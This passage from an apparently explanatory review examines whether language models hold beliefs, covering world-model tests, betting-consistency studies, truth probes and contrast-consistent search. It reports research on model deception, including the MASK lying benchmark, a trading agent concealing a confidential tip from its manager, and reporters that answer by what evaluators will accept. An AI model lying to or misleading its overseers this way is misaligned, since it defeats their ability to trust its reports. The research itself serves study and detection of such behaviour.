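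| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections read by probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict, because a network fails on a pair of routes if even one of 30 sampled continuations has a probability above 1% at every step after the first route but not after the second. A network with a mostly correct map can therefore still score low. But the inconsistencies had practical consequences. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid trips from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced half of the turns, it fell to zero. The network trained on random routes still completed 97% of its trips with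 half of the turns replaced.

The same tests support the original Othello result. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction. Their other network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, scored 0.00 and 0.27, although probes had correctly read the state of more than 90% of the board squares from it. A network may learn more about the rules from random games because they include positions that good players avoid.

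Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a single solution, but its compression score was 0.21, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) continues this work with adversarial sequences (inputs chosen to expose a model's errors) and avoids the sensitive probability threshold. It also warns that probes can make an unsound world model look sound.

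#### Applying a world model to a new task

Kepler could predict the planets' positions, but Newton's laws also explained other things, such as the forces on them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained on orbits also learns Newton's laws. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet.

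The predicted forces were inaccurate, even for our own solar system. A search for a formula that described the network's predictions across many solar systems found a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that was given the true masses, velocities and positions.

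The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path barely depends on its mass, so the original training did little to make the network track mass. This may partly explain why the network predicted forces poorly. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a planet's mass stays the same along its orbit and the predicted forces were poor even within a single orbit.

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues randomly labeled each board 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different move sequences leading to the same board got the same answer. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one at 0.71. Networks were more likely to give two different boards different answers if the boards allowed different moves. Some networks that learned to draw the board made mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

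This limits what we can conclude from the editing experiments, but it does not contradict them. A network may use an internal representation of the board to choose moves and still not use it for an unfamiliar task, especially since further training can teach it to rely on another feature that fits a small set of examples. But if the network uses this representation only to predict the next move, the representation does not meet the criterion of use, which requires a belief to be used more generally.

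### Why a world model is not yet a set of beliefs

Even if a network used a coherent world model for everything, it would still be unclear which parts of that model were the network's beliefs about the questions people ask.

A network learns to track whatever helps it predict its data, which can include people's opinions as well as facts. A good world model of the SmartVault would represent both the diamond's location and what the owners will conclude from the video. Finding such a model would confirm that latent knowledge exists, but it would not show whether the system's answers are based on the diamond's location or on what the owners will conclude.

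A model can also use the same internal structure to represent situations it does not take to be real. For example, a model continuing a story has to track where the hero left the key. If a probe decodes "the key is in the chest", the model could be representing a fact, a detail of the story or something a user asked it to suppose.

### Translating a model's concepts into human ones

Even if researchers knew which part of the network described the real situation, they would still have to express it in human terms. This task is called ontology identification, and one of Christiano and colleagues' proposals failed because of it. The Othello network is a mild case because the translation is simple. People describe discs as black or white, while the network tracks "mine" and "yours", so "mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. But if the researchers had tested their probe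 only on black's turns, "mine" and "black" would have matched in every example. A probe for "mine" would then have looked like a perfect probe for "black", even though it would have got the colour of every disc wrong on white's turns.

A diamond offers more ways to go wrong. In the following invented example, the SmartVault's predictor tracks the position of every atom and has no variable for the diamond. A one-carat diamond consists of about 10²² carbon atoms arranged in a regular lattice. A reporter could translate "the diamond is on the pedestal" in at least two ways:

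- *By structure*: answer yes if there are about 10²² carbon atoms on the pedestal in a diamond lattice.
- *By origin*: answer yes if the pedestal holds nearly all the atoms that made up the diamond when the owners put it there.

| What happens | By structure | By origin | What the owners mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief replaces it with glass | No | No | No |
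| A thief replaces it with a laboratory-grown diamond of the same size | Yes | No | No |
| Extreme heat turns it into graphite | No | Yes | No |

If the owners can check only the first three kinds of case, both translations fit every training label. When a thief leaves a laboratory-grown diamond, the first translation gives the wrong answer. A human simulator would give the same wrong answer by predicting what a person would think after seeing a diamond in the video. The reporter here instead correctly detects a diamond, but answers a slightly different question from the one the owners asked.

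A reporter that required both conditions would get all five cases right. But if the owners had the diamond recut to half its size, the reporter would answer no, while the owners would probably say it was still their diamond. More labels can rule out particular translations, but only if people can recognise the cases being labelled. For some unusual changes, the owners may never have decided what counts as the same diamond, so there may be no correct translation.

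The problem is more serious the further a network's concepts are from ours. Many human concepts are useful to a language model because it learns from text that people wrote using them. They are less useful to a network that learns from physical measurements. The orbit experiment suggests that some human concepts may be missing altogether. If a network has nothing that corresponds to force, a reporter has nothing to translate into a statement about the force on a planet.

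### Propositional interpretability

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that a full translation would require researchers to identify both propositions and propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the diamond is in the vault". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it.

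Much current work identifies only which concepts are active in a system, not the proposition they form. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We would also need to know the system's attitude towards the proposition. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, or it may have the goal of causing one.

Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which one system would read another's computations and keep a running list of its attitudes. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A log for the SmartVault could have separate entries for where the system thinks the diamond is and what it expects the owners to believe, which the owners need to tell apart.

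Chalmers thinks this is possible partly because, in many philosophical theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries and how the system uses it. The Othello experiments tested for both, using probes to test for the information and edits to test for its use. He accepts that the two tests together make a stronger case that the network has an attitude towards a proposition such as "there is a black disc on e4".

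He tries to avoid the dispute about whether such a network has a mind by allowing for generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

#### Obstacles to a thought log

Probes need correct labels, which researchers can generate for a board game but often cannot for the real world. Standard probes also test one proposition at a time, while a useful log would include thoughts that nobody had anticipated. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that partly addresses this second problem. They used separate probes to find names and countries in the activations, and another to find which name the network had linked to which country, and so recovered "Greg lives in Italy" from its parts. The method still covers only the kinds of proposition they built it for. Sparse autoencoders,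 networks that break activations down into many simpler features, can identify active concepts without a list prepared in advance, but they do not usually show how the concepts combine.

A representation that looks like a proposition may also be tied to particular words. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if the edit had changed a belief. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

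A model's written reasoning needs no translation because it is already in sentences, and it can include goals and probabilities as well as beliefs. But Chalmers points out that the reasons it contains for an answer are often false, and that it probably omits many of the attitudes that matter.

Another obstacle comes from externalism, the view that what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. When people there think about "water", they are thinking about that liquid, even if they are just like us inside. The Othello network raises a similar question, because any other process that produced the same sequences of tokens would have led to the same weights. Researchers may therefore need facts about a system's training and environment as well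 as its activations. Chalmers suggests that they could often use descriptions that depend less on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

Researchers have mostly built probes for states that resemble beliefs, and it is not obvious how to extend them to goals or probabilities. To train a probe for goals, researchers would need examples in which they already knew what the system wanted. Chalmers expects AI systems, like people, to tend to do what they believe will bring about what they want, so their choices would be evidence about both their beliefs and their goals.

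## Inferring belief from consistent behaviour

An agent's choices are evidence about its beliefs only if we know something about what it wants. Suppose a woman accepts a bet that wins $3 if it rains and loses $1 if it doesn't. If she cares only about her average winnings, she must think the chance of rain is at least 25%. The scoring rule that Herrmann and Levinstein describe depends on the same assumption. This assumption isn't always true of people. Someone who hates losing money might refuse the bet even while believing the chance of rain is 40%.

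### Why bets work less well on a model

The assumption that the agent wants the winnings is even less safe for a language model, which cannot receive them. Yamin and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify assuming any particular utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) for a model, and hard to make a simulated reward credible. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), for example, models bet an invented currency called LLMCoin, and the paper acknowledges that very little in the experiment would have convinced the models that it mattered.

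Models may also misunderstand the bet. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair betting odds on their own answers. Odds of 1:1 imply 50% confidence, and GPT-4o gave them 55% of the time, or 81% with a shorter prompt.

Researchers can instead write the payoffs into the prompt, as *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does by giving each model an explicit utility function. This specifies the model's goal, but the model may not act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the prompt set severe ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found more consistent behaviour. The models overestimated their chances of success, but their decisions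 fitted those estimates.

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, then asked again after telling them they would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reports. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the reported probabilities changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original prompt. These models may already have been giving their best estimates, or they may not respond to this kind of incentive.

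### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ask a model about the same uncertain fact in many ways, then check whether a single number can explain all the answers. They do not need to know the model's preferences in advance.

They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about two versions of a social science experiment and must judge whether the first version produced a higher average result.

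Each case has 16 prompts. Three are questions about how likely the fact is, answered as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One calls for an ordinary decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also call for a decision, but specify when to act. Four include a probability threshold, four a bet, and four a statement of how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

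The numbers in these twelve prompts match. A bet might win r points if the patient is ill and lose 1 point otherwise. If the probability of illness is z, the average gain is rz − (1 − z), which is positive when z is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then assume that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt j, the probability of acting is

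logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The constants αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case in a domain, and βⱼ is positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ.

For example, suppose α is 4.39 and β is 2 for a prompt. The model then acts about 18% of the time when z is 5%, half the time when z is 10%, and about 83% of the time when z is 20%. A larger β would make the switch more abrupt.

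The equation for the stated probability is

Pr(aⱼ | z) = Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This is a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 with an average of z. A larger φ keeps the reports closer to that average. If z is 0.2, the reports have a standard deviation of 0.10 when φ is 15 and 0.05 when φ is 63. This equation puts z on the scale of a probability. The other two likelihood questions use a version of the first equation adapted for ordered options.

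The important restriction is that the 16 answers vary independently once z is fixed. If a model's bets depended on one quantity and its stated probabilities on another, z could not be used to predict either from the other.

#### Predicting the answers that were left out

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from 64% of the cases, used 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and kept 20% for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

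They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For highly capable models, z explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers, and the concordance index (an extension of AUC to answers with more than two possible values) was between 0.8 and 0.95. Predictions were much worse for less capable models. As z increased, a weak model's probability of acting rose slowly and unevenly, while a strong model's behaviour was closer to a switch at a definite threshold.

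One number can encode almost any behaviour if the equations are complicated enough, so it matters that these are simple. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, and neither noticeably improved the predictions.

In a harder test, they used one α and one β for all the prompts that specify when to act:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

where τⱼ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They could then fit the equation to thresholds and error costs in two domains and use it to predict bets in the third. For the most capable models, the AUC was still close to 1 and z explained about 60–80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably. I.e. strong models' answers have a common structure that carries over to kinds of decision and subjects that the equation has never been fitted to.

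For strong models, the answer to a single question provides most of this information. Smolin and Wilder measured how far the concordance of predictions based on the stated probability alone exceeded the 0.5 expected from guessing, then divided that by the same excess for predictions based on all the other answers. For example, concordances of 0.87 and 0.90 would give a share of 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The measured share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones.

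The fitted thresholds show whether a model also applied the numbers in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to doing so. Weaker models were more reluctant to act when the choice was called a bet, which could be a form of risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can have degrees of belief but do not reliably translate them into the probabilities in the prompts.

### Where statements and actions disagree

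In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. In a separate prompt, they gave the models $100 and the odds from the forecasting site Metaculus, and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs.

The models mostly bet correctly when the probability was obvious. If the market gives a fair coin a 25% chance of landing heads, someone with $100 who wants the highest average winnings should bet it all on heads, while someone with logarithmic utility, who is more cautious, should bet about $33. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every version of this right. On real events, however, each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more than half the time.

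The market price might explain part of the gap, because it is evidence about the event and the models were shown it only when they bet. A model that first estimates 60% and is then shown a price of 75% might reasonably raise its estimate to 70%. A cautious bet would then be smaller, but it would still be on "no" because "yes" would still be overpriced, so this kind of update does not explain the reversals.

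Pal and colleagues found milder inconsistencies elsewhere. They offered models a search tool that always gave the right answer, to be used only when the models were unsure. The models' use of the tool was only moderately related to their confidence. When a user told the models they were wrong, they sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and kept answers they doubted. Better calibration hardly predicted better consistency, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments.

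Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss the quantity that models act on, or models may have no fixed confidence. Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence against the second explanation for stronger, more recent models. But their test is easier to pass, because it estimates each model's thresholds from its behaviour, whereas Pal and colleagues compare the bets directly with the stated numbers.

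#### A test that does not assume any preferences

Yamin and colleagues' method lies between these two. It takes the stated probability at face value but makes no assumption about how much the model values each outcome. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient, its decision should add no information about the diagnosis.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of heart disease, and 20 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 30 of the 100. If its diagnoses add no information beyond the stated probability, about 6 of those 30 should have the disease. If 12 have it, the model used information about these patients that its stated probability left out.

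The researchers ran this test on four models and four sets of patients, and in all 16 combinations the decision added some information to the stated probability. Including the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5.

A second test checks whether a model's choices move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. The researchers looked for any set of values for the three actions (diagnosing the disease, ruling it out and deferring) that would make this true. Nine combinations clearly passed, one failed, and in six the choices may not have changed between some levels of probability.

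A model's decisions can also respond to things that should affect neither its belief nor its action. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 frontier models to predict the direction of a market when prediction was impossible. The models committed to an answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% of the time when they saw the most evidence. Showing them invented figures raised commitment from 24.5% to 36.8%, almost as much as showing them real market data did. Aggarwal attributes the failure to the decision whether to act at all. An observer who treated every commitment as a sign of high confidence would misread these models.

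#### The rules of probability

Stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. If a model gives a patient a 30% chance of being a smoker, and puts the risk of disease at 20% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, it should put the patient's overall risk at 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. Yamin and colleagues asked models for each of these numbers separately and found that the answers usually conflicted by much more than a simple statistical model's estimates did. The models that did best on the decision tests did not necessarily do best on this one.

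In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models often broke basic rules of probability when researchers asked for their estimates in separate conversations. For instance, the probabilities of all possible answers did not add up to 1. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, but there they could see their earlier answers and make the later ones fit. Smolin and Wilder cite similar criticism from Chen and colleagues' *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), and reply that people break these rules too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites evidence that larger models break the rules less often than smaller ones.

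I find that reply partly persuasive. A person who says there is a 30% chance of rain and an 80% chance of no rain still has some view about the weather. But the inconsistency limits how precisely anyone can measure that view.

### Answers under pressure

The studies so far test whether a model's answers agree with each other. The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, tests for lying by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

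Each of the 1,500 examples is about a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt in each example puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, for example when writing a grant proposal or a press statement. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claim to contain new evidence, because these might change the model's belief instead of giving it a reason to hide that belief.

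Another language model converts each of the tested model's replies into a definite answer, such as "above 5%" or "not above 5%", and a program compares the answers. Avoiding the question under pressure does not count as lying. The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46% of them. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

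Ren and colleagues define a lie as requiring an intention to mislead, but MASK builds this intention into its situations and does not check whether the model has it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tried a more direct test with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model plays a trading system that has bought shares after a confidential tip, and its manager then asks a question that gives it a chance to conceal the tip. In one version the manager already knows about the tip, so a false answer cannot mislead her.

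When the manager did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. This suggests that the prospect of misleading someone can affect a model's answer. But the effect depended heavily on wording. The differences were 59 and 25 points when the concealing answer was "no", and only 8 points and 1 point when it was "yes".

Shkolnikov also points out that a false answer may come from random sampling, even when the model gives the true answer a higher probability. In a test with questions about an equipment log, about one in five sampled answers was false in the cases where sampling could produce a false answer. A single false reply under pressure is therefore weaker evidence of a lie than the same reply given repeatedly.

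### Fitting the same equations to predicted acceptance

MASK can detect a lie only if the neutral answer reveals the model's belief. As the knuckle example showed, a model may give the answer evaluators accept with or without pressure. Smolin and Wilder's method has a similar limitation, because their equations don't require z to be about the truth.

Suppose a model bases all 16 answers on its predicted acceptance m, the probability that evaluators would accept the claim that the patient is ill. Its behaviour would then follow

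logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | m) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(m)

and its stated probabilities would have an average of m. These are the original equations with a different letter. The fitted z would equal m, and it would predict the answers that were left out just as well.

Suppose evaluators wrongly think slim people rarely get kidney disease. A model has a 30% degree of belief that a slim patient has the disease, but a predicted acceptance of 12%. It states a probability of about 12%, screens the patient at thresholds of 5% and 10% but not at 20% or 33.3%, and accepts only the bets that pay 9 or 19 points. Smolin and Wilder's method would infer a degree of belief of about 12%, and every answer would seem to confirm that figure.

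Medical records might show that 30% of such patients are ill. This would show that the model's answers are wrong, but not whether the model shares the evaluators' misconception or only predicts what they will accept, because it would give the same answers in either case.

Smolin and Wilder check whether decisions contain information about the true outcome that z leaves out. For highly capable models they find very little, less than 5% on a scale relative to how common the outcome is. Their check is easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues' version, because Smolin and Wilder infer z from all the answers, including the decisions. It could expose a model whose stated probabilities followed m while its decisions followed b, but not one whose answers all followed m. Yamin and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own tests cannot rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated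 system.

A model might apply evaluators' opinions even to bets that pay out on the facts, because training can reward the bets that evaluators approve of, just as it can reward the answers they approve of. The difference between b and m may also be small in Smolin and Wilder's three domains, since evaluators have no known shared misconception about, say, who is a werewolf. If b and m are nearly equal, z is a good estimate of both. The results are therefore good evidence that capable models' answers draw on a shared estimate, but do not show which estimate a model would use when the evaluator is wrong.

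Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, uses "belief" to mean the probability that a model states, without assuming that this probability corresponds to anything inside the model.

### Did the belief exist before the question?

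All of these methods involve asking the model something, and the question may create the answer. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which a user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7.

An answer of 7 does not show that the model had been thinking of 7. Suppose the system picks every token before the final answer without any randomness. Each run of the game then reaches the last question with the same text and the same activations. If the model answers 3 in one run, 7 in another and 8 in a third, these answers cannot be reports of different secret choices, because the runs did not differ until the model answered. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence that the model had already made the choice.

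In his experiment, the two open models had to choose secretly from ten numbered options, and their later answers were spread across all ten. The models could keep a secret choice when the prompt supplied one. When it stated that the choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They could also give the number listed under the option in all 160 cases.

Shkolnikov uses this result to question a study by Luo and colleagues, who found that a model's secret choice seemed to drift during a conversation. He saw similar drift when no choice had been made, and almost none when the prompt had supplied one.

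Unlike a secret number, a fact such as the poverty rate is something the model may have learned in training. MASK's repeated questions also help, because if the answers varied as much as they did in the game, the model would be counted as having no belief. But repetition doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model that said 7 in every game would look consistent without ever having chosen 7.

For ordinary beliefs, it may not matter much whether the belief is in mind at the time. Someone who would always answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France believes that Paris is the capital even while thinking about something else. It matters more for lies, because a model writing a grant proposal might produce a false poverty rate without retrieving the true one, and retrieve it only when asked the neutral question. Shkolnikov makes this objection to a study by Wu and colleagues, which compared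 a model's answer with its later answer to an easier question. The objection also applies to the admissions of lying that Ren and colleagues cite in support of MASK, since a model makes them only after the false statement is in the text.

Asking a model for its confidence can also change its later behaviour. When Pal and colleagues told open models to state their confidence in their first answer, the models became more consistent about when to defend that answer against a user's challenge. One measure of this consistency, which ranges from −1 to +1, rose by 0.19.

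Written reasoning can shape stated probabilities in a similar way. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the passage a model happened to write accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities it stated. In a further test on the same models, they could usually predict a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same passage than from answers that followed a different one, although answers that followed a different passage still helped.

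This suggests that a model starts out inclined towards a range of probabilities and narrows that range as it reasons. If one passage of reasoning leads to 8% and another to 20%, the model may not have had either number before it began to write. Since Smolin and Wilder ask for reasoning first in all their main prompts, z is probably best understood as what the model tends to conclude about a case, rather than a number it already had when it read the question.

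Shkolnikov claims that a model's later answers are poor evidence of its earlier beliefs, but he does not claim that models have no beliefs. He suggests that activations could provide better evidence, because researchers can record them before anyone asks the question.

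## Looking for truth in a model's activations

Recording a model's activations is easy, but it is harder to work out which pattern in thousands of numbers, if any, means that the model represents a claim as true. Some researchers learn the pattern from statements that people have labelled true or false. Others use no labels and search for a pattern with the logical properties of truth, such as taking opposite values for a statement and its negation.

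### Learning from labelled statements

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. About half were true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the rest were false, such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They trained a classifier, a small neural network, to predict from a language model's activations at one layer whether a statement was true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they did this for five of the model's 32 layers, training the classifier on five topics and testing it on the sixth. A classifier that had learned only which cities are in which countries would fail this test.

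Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four criteria for a belief-like state, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). On the original six topics, the probes classified 69–88% of the statements correctly. The researchers then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

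| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics, with few negations | Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Other topics, with few negations | Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| All topics, plus 550 negated statements about companies | Negated scientific facts | 53–60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so if it scored 82% on the original statements, it would score only 18% on the negated ones. The measured 37–41% is above 18% but well below 82%, which suggests that the negation affected the probes' output, but not enough. The probes in the last row had been trained on the original version of every fact in the test, as well as on other negations, and still did only slightly better than guessing.

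Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that matches truth in the training statements but not elsewhere, such as "true and contains no negation". Similarly, an image classifier trained on photos where all the cows stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand may label a cow on a beach as a camel.

They also point out that an accurate probe does not necessarily show what the model believes. Suppose a forecaster has an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong, and makes good forecasts by reversing them. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but the uncle believes the opposite.

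### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are least reliable on the questions where people most need the model's help. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore designed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't use labels.

Burns and colleagues take yes-or-no questions and write each one out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one statement in each contrast pair is true. But the statements also differ in their last word, and a probe could easily learn to detect that word instead of the truth. To prevent this, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements.

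They then fit a linear probe that turns the activations for each statement into a number p between 0 and 1. With x⁺ for the "Yes" statement and x⁻ for the "No" statement, the loss for one pair is

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could make this term zero by giving every statement 0.5, so the second term penalises a pair unless one of its numbers is close to 0. The table shows the loss for two pairs with invented values of p.

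| Question | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The average loss is 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always gives 0.5. To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). This gives 0.85 for the cats, so the answer is yes, and 0.10 for the sum, so the answer is no.

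The loss does not specify which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate, so its accuracy could not fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, story endings and general knowledge. It left one model out of the averages because that model had been trained on most of these sets. For the other five, the CCS probe, which was trained without labels, averaged 71.2% accuracy, slightly higher than the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS found only part of the information that a linear probe could read. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the tasks, which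 suggests that what it learned was not specific to one kind of question.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This mattered only for UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe was evidently not just reproducing the model's output, but it is less clear that the model knew the answers and was imitating the errors, because a prefix with correct answers affected the models in much the same way.

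Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30B, using plain statements and their negations as the contrast pairs. The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50–57% of the time. At two of the three layers tested, the probe gave nearly every statement without a negation a number close to 1 and nearly every negated statement a number close to 0. It had learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activation.

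They add that a CCS probe's output is not a degree of belief, even when the probe finds truth. If a model gave a claim a probability of 60%, probe outputs of 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation would have a loss of 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the loss to 0.0001, so training favours extreme numbers however uncertain the model is.

### Why consistency does not identify truth

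Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a perfect loss.

Let h be any such property, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss is

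(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = (h − h)² + 0 = 0

The second term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The proof never uses what h means.

For example, suppose each question is whether a film review is positive, and the prompt includes the opinion of someone called Alice. The statement x⁺ is that the review is positive, and x⁻ is that it is negative. One probe tracks which statement is true, and another tracks which one Alice agrees with.

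| Review | Alice's opinion | "True": p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | "Alice agrees": p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Positive | Negative | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Negative | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

For the positive review that Alice calls negative, the loss of the "true" probe is (1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0, and the loss of the "Alice agrees" probe is (0 − (1 − 1))² + min(0, 1)² = 0. The two probes have the same loss even though they give opposite answers to half of the questions. A probe that tracks whether most evaluators would accept "yes" also has this loss.

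A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p with 1 − p for both statements in a pair reverses the probe's answer to that question. For the cats, 0.9 and 0.2 would become 0.1 and 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues show that doing this for any set of questions leaves any probe's loss unchanged, provided that the second term treats numbers close to 1 in the same way as numbers close to 0. So if some probe achieves a given loss, a probe with any other set of answers can achieve it too.

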